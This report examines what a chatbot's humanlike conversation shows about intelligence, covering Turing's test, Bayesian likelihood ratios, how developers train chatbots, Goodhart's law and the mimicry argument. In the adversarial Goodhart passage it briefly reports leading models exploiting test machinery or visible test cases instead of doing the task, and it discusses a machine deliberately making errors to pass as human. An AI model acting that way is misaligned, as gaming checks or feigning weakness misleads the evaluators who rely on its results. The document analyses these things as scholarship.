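# Training machines to converse like humans, and what their conversation then shows about intelligence

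## Why conversation was taken as evidence of intelligence

Conversational tests judge a machine by what it writes in conversation with people. The best known is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. Some historians trace the idea to René Descartes, who described a language test in the seventeenth century. For decades, the Turing test was mostly a topic for philosophers and the basis of small contests, because people could identify the programs of the time as machines by asking fairly simple questions.

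Developers train the chatbots of the 2020s on an enormous amount of human writing and then adjust them toward replies that people like. Many people who exchange text with such a system judge it humanlike, intelligent or convincing, an outcome this report calls "conversational success". Observers used to take conversational success as a sign of an underlying capacity, such as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If training can produce the success directly, it may be weaker evidence of that capacity than it once was. How much weaker is a separate question from whether any current system is intelligent. Throughout this report, "intelligence" means the ability to reach goals and solve problems across many situations, including new ones, whatever the inner process.

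### The imitation game

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which by asking typed questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that most later writers use, the interrogator has to tell the machine from a human of either sex.

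The typed format was meant to keep physical differences out of the contest, so that a machine would not lose because it lacked human skin. It also lets the interrogator ask about almost any field of human activity. Turing's sample questions include an addition problem, a chess endgame and a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines, saying it has no gift for poetry.

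Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The interrogator would then be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Commentators disagree about whether this prediction also sets the standard for passing the test. Proudfoot (2024) reports in *The Turing Test* that some think it does, others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator, and others use the error rate in the game between the man and the woman. Turing did not specify how long the test should last or how many games it should include.

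Turing's clearest explanation of why conversation should count as evidence of intelligence is in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing pointed to the oral examination, which tests whether a candidate understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined a machine being examined on its sonnet, which opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A recording of a sonnet, which Turing took to be the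 sort of "easy contrivance" Jefferson had in mind, could not sustain such an exchange, because each question depends on the previous answer.

*Can Machines Think?* (Dennett, 2004), an essay that dates from 1985, sets out the assumption behind such an examination. The interrogator can ask only a handful of questions but wants to learn about an ability that covers indefinitely many situations. Dennett argued that a few well-chosen questions are enough, because nothing without broad ability could answer them all. He called this the quick-probe assumption, a probe being a question or exchange used to find out whether a system has a capacity. The assumption is plausible because a builder who cannot foresee the questions has to prepare for all of them, and general ability seems to be the only practical way to do so. This reasoning depends on what people can build and how they build it, so the assumption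 could hold for programs that engineers write by hand and fail for systems made in another way.

### Three readings of a pass

Commentators disagree about what it would show if a machine passed the test, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing different interpretations of the test.

On one reading, the test defines thinking as doing well in the game, so a machine is intelligent if and only if it passes. French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, calls it a "simple operational definition of intelligence". Turing's own remarks count against this reading. He considered the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called the objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, quotes him as saying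 in a 1952 BBC broadcast, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". Many familiar complaints, for instance that an intelligent being might not share human culture or might refuse to pretend, apply only to the definition and leave open what a pass would show.

A weaker reading, which Proudfoot attributes to Turing, takes a pass as sufficient for thinking and draws no conclusion from a failure. In its strict logical form, this reading requires that nothing unintelligent could pass. Many philosophers reject that, often by pointing to Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up each reply in a vast stored table. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, nevertheless found it hard to dismiss the sense that only "orneriness" would lead anyone to deny the intelligence of a machine that had passed a real and full test. The two views are compatible, because a pass may not logically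 entail intelligence but still be a very reliable sign of it among the machines people can build.

Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, proposed treating a pass as inductive evidence that a machine thinks. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000), in *Turing Test: 50 Years Later*, describe Moor's two reasons for considering this evidence good. The format lets an interrogator test, directly or indirectly, virtually every activity that would count as a sign of thinking. It also encourages severe testing, because a machine cannot pass through skill at one task, however complex. Moor accepted that later findings, including findings about the machine's internal operation, could overturn the verdict, but he denied that anyone needs them before drawing the inference. His example of a later finding, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, is the discovery that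 a human had secretly been running the machine by remote control.

Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that Moor had not shown thinking to be the best explanation of a pass. He argued that the computer's physical structure, program and surroundings could explain the same behaviour without mentioning thought. Moor replied that explanations at different levels need not compete, just as an account of the circuits does not compete with an account of the program. The reply seems right, but some explanations do compete. One is that a hidden operator gave the answers, since he would produce the pass whether or not the machine could think. Training could be another, if it would have made the system converse well whether or not it could think. Moor's point about levels does not answer an explanation of that kind.

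Proudfoot rejects the inductive reading too. In a 1948 report, Turing had called intelligence an "emotional concept", meaning that whether an observer calls something intelligent depends partly on the observer's state of mind and training. She concludes that, on his view, there is no observer-independent fact that passing the test could be evidence for. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, similarly holds that whether people consider language models intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is". That may be correct about the everyday word, but it does not apply to functional intelligence, since whether a system can find the fault in an unfamiliar computer program does not depend on how anybody responds to the system. The inductive reading still makes sense for such a capacity, and it has the advantage of letting the strength of the evidence vary.

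### Seeming human and being able

The game measures whether a machine seems human, which is different from whether it is intelligent. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about thirty seconds before answering 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Whether or not Turing intended this error, he argued later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine. A machine may therefore have to hide an ability to pass as human. In *Intelligence is not deception*, Pantsar (2025) regards this as the main defect of the usual versions of the test and asks why anyone should tie intelligence to the ability to deceive.

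ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT experimented with in the 1960s, is a famous case of the opposite failure. It played a psychotherapist by giving canned responses to key words the user typed. Some users believed that it understood them and asked for time alone with it. Communications of the ACM reported that speakers at a London meeting in October 2025, held on the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, argued that people are too easy to fool and that researchers should retire the Turing test.

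ELIZA is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Turing's interrogator knows one of the two witnesses is a machine and is trying to find out which. ELIZA's users had no such task. Rapaport, using Dennett's terms, distinguishes "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing", and ELIZA's users were having the friendly kind. Their reactions show that unguarded people attribute understanding to a program on very little evidence, which matters a good deal for ordinary chatbot use but less for a well-run test.

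Performance, which is what a system does on one occasion, also differs from capacity, which is what it can do over a range of occasions, most of which nobody will observe. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, noted that a system may pass the test by accident, or fail it on some occasion despite having the disposition to pass. Anyone who infers intelligence from conversation is thus using a small sample of replies to infer an ability that covers many problems, including problems unlike any in the sample. The inference does not extend to inner experience. Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, separates what a machine can do, which observers can test, from thinking as an internal state; functional intelligence concerns only what the machine can do.

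### How far a pass should change a belief

The inductive reading is incomplete because Turing never stated how much a given level of success in the game should raise anyone's confidence that the machine is intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the test "greatly underspecified" for this reason. In probability theory, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence should change that confidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the system has the capacity, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the system lacks it.

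likelihood ratio = P(pass, given the capacity) ÷ P(pass, given no capacity)

Bayes' theorem then says that the odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems have the capacity, and that systems with it pass 90% of the time while systems without it pass 1% of the time. Then 90 systems with the capacity would pass, as would 9 of the 900 without it. A pass would therefore raise the probability that a system has the capacity from 10% to 90 in 99, or about 91%. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio of 90 raises them from 1:9 to 90:9.

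If the pass rate among systems without the capacity rises from 1% to 60% and nothing else changes, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5. Of the 900 systems that lack the capacity, 540 now pass, so the 90 capable systems that pass are 90 out of 630, or about 14%. Capable systems converse as well as before, but because the others now pass much more often, a result that was nearly conclusive raises the probability only from 10% to 14%. Passing is still not evidence that a system lacks the capacity, since it raises the probability slightly.

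These rates are invented for the arithmetic. Measuring them would require a way to tell, without relying on conversation, which systems have the capacity. But we can still tell whether many factors strengthen or weaken the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the amount of questioning, the skill of the interrogator, the skill of the human witness and the number of sessions among the factors that affect its strength. Long, expert questioning strengthens the evidence to the extent that it lowers the pass rate of systems without the capacity more than that of systems with it.

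According to the encyclopedia's entry, enough long sessions with different experts can make a lucky pass as unlikely as desired. That is correct when passes are due to chance, since a system with a 1% chance of passing each independent session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing two in a row. But if a system without the capacity passes because of how its developers trained it, that cause is present in every session, so a second pass adds much less evidence than the first.

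It was fair to assume a low false-pass rate for the last century's programs if the questioning was demanding. Entrants in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, were easy to detect with unsubtle questions. Programs did better in looser events, where PC Therapist fooled half the judges in 1991 and Eugene Goostman fooled 33% in 2014, though both trials were very small. The low rate therefore held only when the questioning was hard and the programs' makers had no easy way to supply humanlike answers on every subject.

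### How developers produce a chatbot

Pantsar interprets Turing as opposing training machines specifically to pass the test, although Turing also considers a machine "programmed for playing the game" in his 1950 paper. Developers of commercial chatbots generally aim to make a useful product rather than to play Turing's game. They work in stages that reward different things.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. The network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Small adjustments to the network's numbers, repeated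 over trillions of pieces, lower the average penalty. Pretraining thus rewards likeness to the training distribution, the range of texts in the training data weighted by how often each kind occurs. It can also reward ability, because where a text contains a worked sum, a network that can do the sum will predict the last line better than one that cannot.

Descriptions of chatbots often cover only pretraining and leave out post-training, the later training that shapes a model's replies with examples, human preferences or checks of correctness. Rapaport adopts a definition of a language model as a system "trained only on the task of string prediction", and Sarah Dillon of Cambridge University told the London meeting that language models are "just sequence prediction machines". These descriptions fit a model that has only been pretrained.

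Developers usually begin post-training by having the model imitate examples of good replies to requests, which rewards likeness again, this time to the replies of a helpful assistant. Preference tuning follows. In its common form, people see two replies to the same request and choose the better one, and developers use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two replies people will prefer. The reward model gives each reply a score, and the standard formula turns the scores into a prediction:

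P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If one reply scores two points higher than another, raters are predicted to prefer it about 88% of the time. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This stage rewards what raters approve of, which includes correct answers when they can recognise them but may also include fluency, warmth or confidence. The scores may therefore become less informative once they are the target of training, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

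In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts mathematical problems with known answers, or writes programs that must pass a set of tests. An automatic check decides the reward, so a wrong answer earns nothing, however charming it is. If this training succeeds, it gives the model abilities that no amount of pleasant conversation would have shown. Anyone who knows that a system has been trained this way therefore has a reason to start from a prior higher than 10%, but this does not make a pass in conversation any stronger as evidence.

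A persona prompt is an instruction to speak as a particular kind of person, such as a shy student who types in lower case and makes spelling mistakes. It gives the model a human manner without any training, so the model's adjustable numbers stay the same, and whoever runs the system can add or remove it in a minute. In some recent Turing tests it has made a large difference to the result.

The phrase "tuned to sound human" is therefore true only of some systems and some stages. Developers tune many assistants to say that they are AI, and without a persona prompt, such an assistant will usually lose Turing's game at the first direct question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy had already described this case, noting that the question "Are you a machine?" would immediately distinguish people from machines that refuse, on moral grounds, to lie or pretend. Their failure would show almost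 nothing about their capacity, because capable and incapable systems would give the same answer.

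## How training toward a measure changes what it shows

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and began as a remark about monetary policy. To help control inflation, central banks in the early 1970s tended to target whichever measure of the money supply had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and swings in interest rates would have disturbed them anyway, but as Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. He meant this as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

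The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997) is about the audit of British universities. One of its examples is the upper second, a class of degree that separates students less well the more everyone expects them to get it. Her version is broader than Goodhart's, and stronger because it leaves out his "tend to". Taken literally, it would make a conversational test worthless as soon as anyone trained a system to do well in it. How much value the test loses, if any, depends on how the training raises the score.

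### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a high score can break the link between a measure and the goal it stands for. For chatbots, the measure is conversational success and the goal is the underlying capacity. The paper's examples include wind speeds and school tests, but each variant has a counterpart in conversation.

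Regressional Goodhart comes from selecting the highest scorers on an imperfect measure, because their scores tend to overstate their quality. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a chatbot, and chance differences in judges and topics give their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points. The top-rated version will then score, on average, about 15 points above its true level. Something similar can happen on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite an audit which found that some companies privately tested many variants and published only the best performer.

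Extremal Goodhart occurs when pushing for a high score leads outside the range in which people observed a link between the score and what it is meant to measure. Among people, fluent conversation about law, cookery and organic chemistry usually comes with an ability to learn, since nobody has time to memorise what others have said on every subject. A network that has processed trillions of pieces of text is far outside the human range, so the pattern may not hold for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they involve a sharp change in behaviour.

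In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the measure, or on something connected with it, without improving the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to score longer answers higher, and optimising that score produces longer answers that are no better. A persona prompt intervenes more directly on a chatbot's manner. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of intervention "metric manipulation" and give the example of a teacher who changes the grades.

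Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with aims of its own. The makers of the contest program Eugene Goostman presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse gaps in its knowledge and its English. The system under test can also be the party that exploits the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set that possibility aside in 2022 because the models in its experiments were not powerful enough to do this. That reason no longer holds for leading models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a report by the evaluation organisation METR on leading models that exploited the test machinery or visible test cases instead of completing the task. Jonathan Birch describes a closely related "gaming problem", in which a marker loses its value because a system has the means and the incentive to show it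 whether or not the system has what the marker is meant to indicate.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of this list, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is only partly right. Central banks chose the measure with the steadiest record, and that record may have been partly luck, which would explain some of the later decline. But regressional Goodhart does differ from the other variants, because picking the highest scorer does not change the relationship between scores and capacity. An evaluator who knows how noisy the scores are can therefore correct for the noise with Bayes' theorem, which is why *Embedded Agency* considers this variant the easiest to beat. In the other variants, the old relationship may no longer hold,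 and an evaluator who still relies on it will then reach the wrong answer however careful the calculation.

It can be hard to tell which variant caused a particular failure. Ulurmak and Kurban call the four variants "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" when applied to language models. If a highly rated chatbot gives long and empty answers, its reward model may have scored longer answers higher, or its developers may have picked it from many versions after a lucky set of ratings. A fresh set of ratings would remove the luck but not a lasting preference for long answers.

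### Measure, goal and discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the problem with a simple model:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G is the goal, and the discrepancy ξ (xi) is everything else that affects the measure. For a chatbot, G might be its ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and M might be the average rating people give its conversations. The discrepancy would include charm, confidence, humanlike phrasing and luck.

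Suppose that G and ξ are independent, that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that both have an average of zero. The best estimate of the goal for a system with score m is then

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity is spread. If both variances are 1, each extra point of score raises the estimate of the goal by 0.5. Now suppose that developers learn to raise ratings through charm, and some are much better at it than others, so that the discrepancy's variance grows from 1 to 9. Each extra point then raises the estimate by only 0.1. A system that scores four points above average would have had an estimated ability two points above average before the change, but only 0.4 points above average after it. The correlation between score and ability falls from about 0.71 to 0.32. The systems may be exactly as able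 as before, and the score is still evidence of ability, but it is much weaker evidence.

Very large discrepancies between the goal and the measure are extremely rare under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang investigated what happens when they are more common, as in a heavy-tailed distribution. They examined the correlation between goal and measure among only the top scorers as they made the selection stricter. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection on the measure becomes useless for the goal, and strong when it becomes harmful. With normal discrepancies, the correlation among the top scorers approaches zero extremely slowly, and the average value of the goal keeps rising.

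The result can be much worse if the discrepancy between the measure and the goal follows a power law, in which the probability of an extreme value falls slowly, as a power of its size. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang combined such a discrepancy with a goal that ranges from 0 to 1, stricter selection at first improved the average value of the goal, then reduced it until the selected systems were no better on average than systems chosen at random.

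This happens because the highest scores come mostly from extreme discrepancies, and power-law discrepancies that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by a lot. Discrepancies above a threshold x average x + x ÷ (β − 2), where β describes how quickly the tail thins out. If β is 3.5 and the cutoff score is 10, systems with ability 0 need a discrepancy of at least 10 to reach the cutoff, and those that reach it score about 16.7 on average. Systems with ability 1 need a discrepancy of only 9, and those that reach the cutoff average 16. Among systems above the cutoff, the less able ones therefore tend to score higher.

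The outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If ability also follows a power law, and extreme ability is more common than extreme discrepancy, the correlation between score and ability among the top scorers approaches 1, so a very high score is excellent evidence of ability. Which case applies to chatbots can't be determined by mathematics alone, because it depends on how ability and charm vary among them.

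Even when a measure correlates strongly with what it is meant to measure across all systems, the system that scores highest can still perform poorly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm, using a measure that underestimated how addicted users would become to what they saw. The correlation between measured and true user satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They do not consider such a simple example compelling evidence about real systems.

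Most of their theorems also assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, an assumption that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops. That assumption is doubtful for chatbots, since a developer with a weak model may have more reason to work on its charm. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that some gap between goal and measure is unavoidable, that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful, and that strong optimisation plausibly leads to harm by default. The theorems don't provide enough support for the last claim, because they include harmless cases as well as harmful ones. But the difficulty of locating the point where harm begins does apply to conversation. Ratings can keep rising both before and after that point, so an evaluator would need a separate measure of ability to notice that a system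 had passed it.

### Equal and unequal gains

Training toward conversational success can leave the differences between systems intact. If it adds ten points to every system's score, the ranking stays the same, and an extra point is as informative as before. In the model, the discrepancy's average rises but its variance does not. However, a fixed pass mark, such as fooling 30 per cent of interrogators, would let through systems that previously fell just short.

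As scores approach the top of a scale, gains cannot remain equal, because the leading systems run out of room to improve and the others catch up. Ulurmak and Kurban report a 2026 analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. It found high or very high saturation in 29, meaning that the top systems' scores had become closer and harder to tell apart.

In *Muddled Information* (2019), the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik modelled people who differ in two ways. Each person has a "natural action", what they would do if nobody were judging, and a "gaming ability", how easily they can go beyond it. School testing is one application, since pupils differ in what they know and in how easily they can raise their scores for the occasion. Observers see only the result and want to infer the natural action. Frankel and Kartik found that as the stakes rise, the result reveals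 less about natural actions and more about gaming ability.

A simple version with quadratic costs shows why. Let η be a person's natural score, γ the person's gaming ability and b the reward for each point. If raising the score from η to x costs (x − η)² ÷ 2γ, the person does best by choosing

x = η + bγ

If everyone has the same gaming ability, the reward raises all scores equally and observers can subtract the increase. If gaming ability varies, bγ behaves like the discrepancy ξ, and its variance grows with the square of the reward. Suppose η and γ are independent and each has a variance of 1. Tripling the reward from 1 to 3 then increases the variance of the discrepancy from 1 to 9, which reduces the value of a point from 0.5 to 0.1, as in the earlier example.

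For chatbots, gaming ability is roughly a developer's skill and budget for pleasing listeners without improving the system's capacity. If all developers had equal gaming ability, ratings would still rank their systems correctly by capacity. But if one company can afford far more work on tone and personality than another, a difference in ratings may reflect that work rather than any difference in capacity.

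Evaluators can sometimes limit the damage. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022), Frankel and Kartik argue that decision-makers should commit in advance to giving manipulable data less weight than would otherwise seem best, because this weakens the incentive to manipulate it. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (2023), Hennessy and Goodhart show how to make manipulation-proof predictions when the cost of manipulation is known and takes certain forms. Outsiders who talk to a chatbot are in a worse position, since they seldom know what it cost the developer to improve the system's manner separately from its abilities.

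### Why more questions may not help

When a system passes two tests because of the same part of its training, the second pass adds less evidence than the first. A made-up example shows how much less.

Suppose that a system with the capacity passes every probe. A system without it is a good imitator with probability m, in which case it also passes every probe. Otherwise it passes each probe with probability q, independently of the others. A system without the capacity then passes n probes in a row with probability m + (1 − m)qⁿ. The likelihood ratio is therefore

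likelihood ratio after n passes = 1 ÷ (m + (1 − m)qⁿ)

As n increases, qⁿ shrinks toward zero but m stays the same, so the ratio can never exceed 1/m. The following table uses q = 1/3.

| Passes in a row | No good imitators (m = 0) | 1% good imitators (m = 0.01) | 50% good imitators (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 243 | 71 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 100 | about 2 |

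If the probability of the capacity was 10% beforehand, ten passes raise it to 99.98% when there are no good imitators and to about 92% when m is 0.01. When m is 0.5, they raise it only to about 18%, and a thousand more passes would make almost no difference.

Passes lose value in this way because each one also raises the chance that a system without the capacity is a good imitator. With m = 0.5, a single pass raises that chance from 50% to 75%. Such a system will therefore probably pass the next probe too, so the second pass multiplies the odds that the system being tested has the capacity by only 1.2, compared with 1.5 for the first.

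The table's numbers are only illustrative. Real systems with the capacity would sometimes fail, so a perfect record would be weaker evidence than the table suggests. But real imitators may sometimes fail too. One that passes 95% of probes has a 60% chance of passing ten in a row and less than a 1% chance of passing a hundred, so a long enough examination would probably expose it. The ceiling of 1/m applies only to imitators that never fail on the kind of question the interrogator is asking.

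The value of m also depends on the kind of question. A system that imitates small talk perfectly may be very bad at finding the flaw in a new argument. Asking another fifty questions about hobbies would not raise the ceiling, but asking a question that fewer imitators can answer would. In these terms, Dennett's quick-probe assumption is that m is close to zero for a few well-chosen questions.

If the answers to a test leak into the training data, m can rise even for difficult technical questions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems taken from real software projects. Landgrebe and Smith recount that OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after an audit found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions. A model that has memorised the solutions can pass many problems for that one reason, so its passes are not independent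 evidence of programming ability. Landgrebe and Smith believe that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, but they accept that a model may still have a capability that a compromised test cannot establish.

### When a target remains a good measure

A target remains a good measure when the only way to score higher on it is to advance the goal. The height of the bar an athlete can clear measures how high she can jump, however hard she trains, because she can clear a higher bar only by jumping higher. In the model, this means that every available way of raising M works by raising G, so training does not change the discrepancy ξ.

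Some conversational tasks come close to meeting this condition. If an interrogator asks a chatbot to repair a program written that morning and then runs the result, a charming reply will not make the program work. Asking the chatbot to describe the disappointment of failing an exam is a much weaker test, because a system could learn to write a convincing description from other people's descriptions. Evaluators can also manage with a weaker condition, that improving the capacity is the easiest way to improve the score. Dennett's quick-probe assumption relied on something like this, but a developer with an enormous collection of human conversation may have an easier way to improve the score.

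Even when a score requires real skill at a task, that skill may be weak evidence of intelligence. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, made this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). With unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, he argued, developers can reach arbitrarily high skill at a given task without giving the system any ability to handle other tasks. A person who plays chess well learned the game using abilities that are useful elsewhere, but a chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how difficult it is to generalise from that experience.

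This argument applies to conversation because developers have so much human writing to train on. A chatbot may have been trained on thousands of discussions of almost any topic an interrogator is likely to raise, and its skill in discussing them could come from that training without extending much further.

Unlike functional intelligence, Chollet's definition takes account of how efficiently a system learned. A chatbot that needs vastly more text than a child to learn to solve unfamiliar problems, but then solves them reliably, has functional intelligence. Chollet would rate it lower than a system that reached the same level with less experience. His argument therefore does not show that a system with extensive training lacks functional intelligence. It does give evaluators a reason to discount success on tasks that resemble the training data, because such success is weak evidence that the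 system can handle unfamiliar tasks.

### Using the same evidence twice

Philosophers of science have a related debate about theories. An observation seems to support a theory less if a scientist adjusted the theory to fit it than if the theory predicted it independently. John Worrall, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, defended a principle called use-novelty, which says that evidence supports a theory only if nobody used that evidence to construct it. The evidence can still be older than the theory. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, but on this view the anomaly supports the theory because Einstein did not construct the theory to fit it.

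Worrall later allowed that evidence can give a theory limited support even when scientists used it to build the theory. If they use measurements to set an adjustable constant, those measurements support the resulting version of the theory over versions with other values. The measurements do not support the theory's central idea, because it would have survived any result.

A similar distinction applies to chatbots, though the parallel is imperfect because developers use human conversation to build a system rather than to form a hypothesis about it. If a chatbot trained on conversation converses well, that is good evidence that the training worked, but much weaker evidence that it worked by giving the chatbot a more general capacity.

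In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), the philosopher Deborah Mayo judges a hypothesis by whether it has passed a severe test, meaning one that it would very probably have failed if it were false. She therefore disagrees that using evidence twice is the fundamental problem. In one of her examples, someone calculates the average test score of a class from the students' scores. The resulting hypothesis about the average is built entirely out of the data, yet the data support it about as strongly as data can. An explanation that someone would have adjusted to fit any result has not passed a severe test, because it was never at risk of failing.

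Mayo's approach suits chatbots better than a blanket rule against evidence that resembles the training data. Suppose a model practised arithmetic during training and then correctly multiplies two new twelve-digit numbers without a calculator. The result is still evidence that it can multiply, because a system that could not would almost certainly get the answer wrong. A warm and fluent reply to someone who has lost a parent is a much less severe test of problem-solving ability, because a chatbot trained on many such replies would probably write a good one even if it could not solve an unfamiliar problem.

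## The argument from mimicry and the objections to it

Many critics of chatbots describe them as mimics. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, Johannes Jaeger has proposed replacing the phrase "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry", and Dennett warned in 2023 against "counterfeit people". In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) observe that people who argue this way have not generally explained what mimicry is or why it should raise doubts. Their own explanation concerns consciousness. The corresponding argument about intelligence is simpler and does not need a definition of mimicry.

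### The argument in three steps

1. Conversational success supports the claim that a system has a capacity only to the extent that the success would be less likely if the system lacked it.
2. Training on human dialogue makes conversational success likely even in a system that lacks the capacity.
3. Conversational success by a system trained in this way is therefore weak evidence that it has the capacity.

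The first premise restates the likelihood ratio in words. The conclusion follows however well systems with the capacity converse, because they cannot succeed more than 100% of the time. If systems without the capacity succeed at least half the time, the ratio cannot exceed 2, for the same reason that good imitators limit it to at most 1/m.

The second premise is easy to confuse with the claim that training on dialogue makes success likely. Two developers might each train 100 systems on dialogue, and 90 of each developer's systems might converse successfully. If 45 of the first developer's successful systems have the capacity, the other 45 lack it, as do the 10 that fail. So 45 of the 55 systems without the capacity succeed, or 82%, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. If 88 of the second developer's successful systems have the capacity, only 2 of the 12 systems without it succeed, and the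 ratio is 6. Training produces successful conversation equally often for both developers, but success is much better evidence of the capacity in the second case. To establish the premise, a sceptic needs to know how often trained systems without the capacity succeed.

The answer also depends on what counts as success. The premise could easily be true of a pleasant five-minute chat but false of an hour of questioning by a specialist.

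### Model, mimic and receiver

Schwitzgebel and Pober take their account of mimicry from biology. It involves a model, a mimic and a receiver. The model has a visible feature that normally indicates some other feature, as a monarch butterfly's wing pattern indicates that it is toxic. The mimic has a similar visible feature because of how receivers react to the resemblance, given what the feature indicates in the model. In the usual telling, viceroy butterflies evolved to look like monarchs because birds that avoid monarchs also avoid viceroys.

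Mimicry differs from ordinary imitation in that it requires a receiver, an observer whose reaction explains the mimic's behaviour. Someone who follows another person's route across stepping stones to keep her feet dry is imitating him but not mimicking him, because no observer's reaction explains what she does. The receiver need not be fooled. A parrot's owner knows that the parrot is not a person, and passers-by laugh at a street mime who copies a depressed person's walk because they know he is acting.

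On this account, a language model that has only been pretrained is a mimic of human writers. Its output resembles theirs because developers want text that readers will interpret as meaningful. When a person writes that Sacramento is the capital of California, the sentence normally indicates that she knows it. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that inferring the same knowledge from a chatbot's identical sentence requires substantial further argument.

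The mimicry argument about consciousness has two premises. The first is that when something has a visible feature because of mimicry, that feature is not normally enough to infer the further feature it indicates in the thing being mimicked. The second is that an important range of AI systems are "consciousness mimics", which have features that indicate consciousness in people, but have them because of mimicry. The argument concludes that nobody can infer consciousness in these systems from those features.

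The conclusion is that mimicry undercuts the inference, removing the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, compares this to a zoo. A visitor who sees a horse-shaped animal with black and white stripes can ordinarily infer that it is a zebra. If she learns that the keepers care only about delighting naive visitors, she can no longer be so sure, because they may have painted stripes on a mule, but she has not learned that they did.

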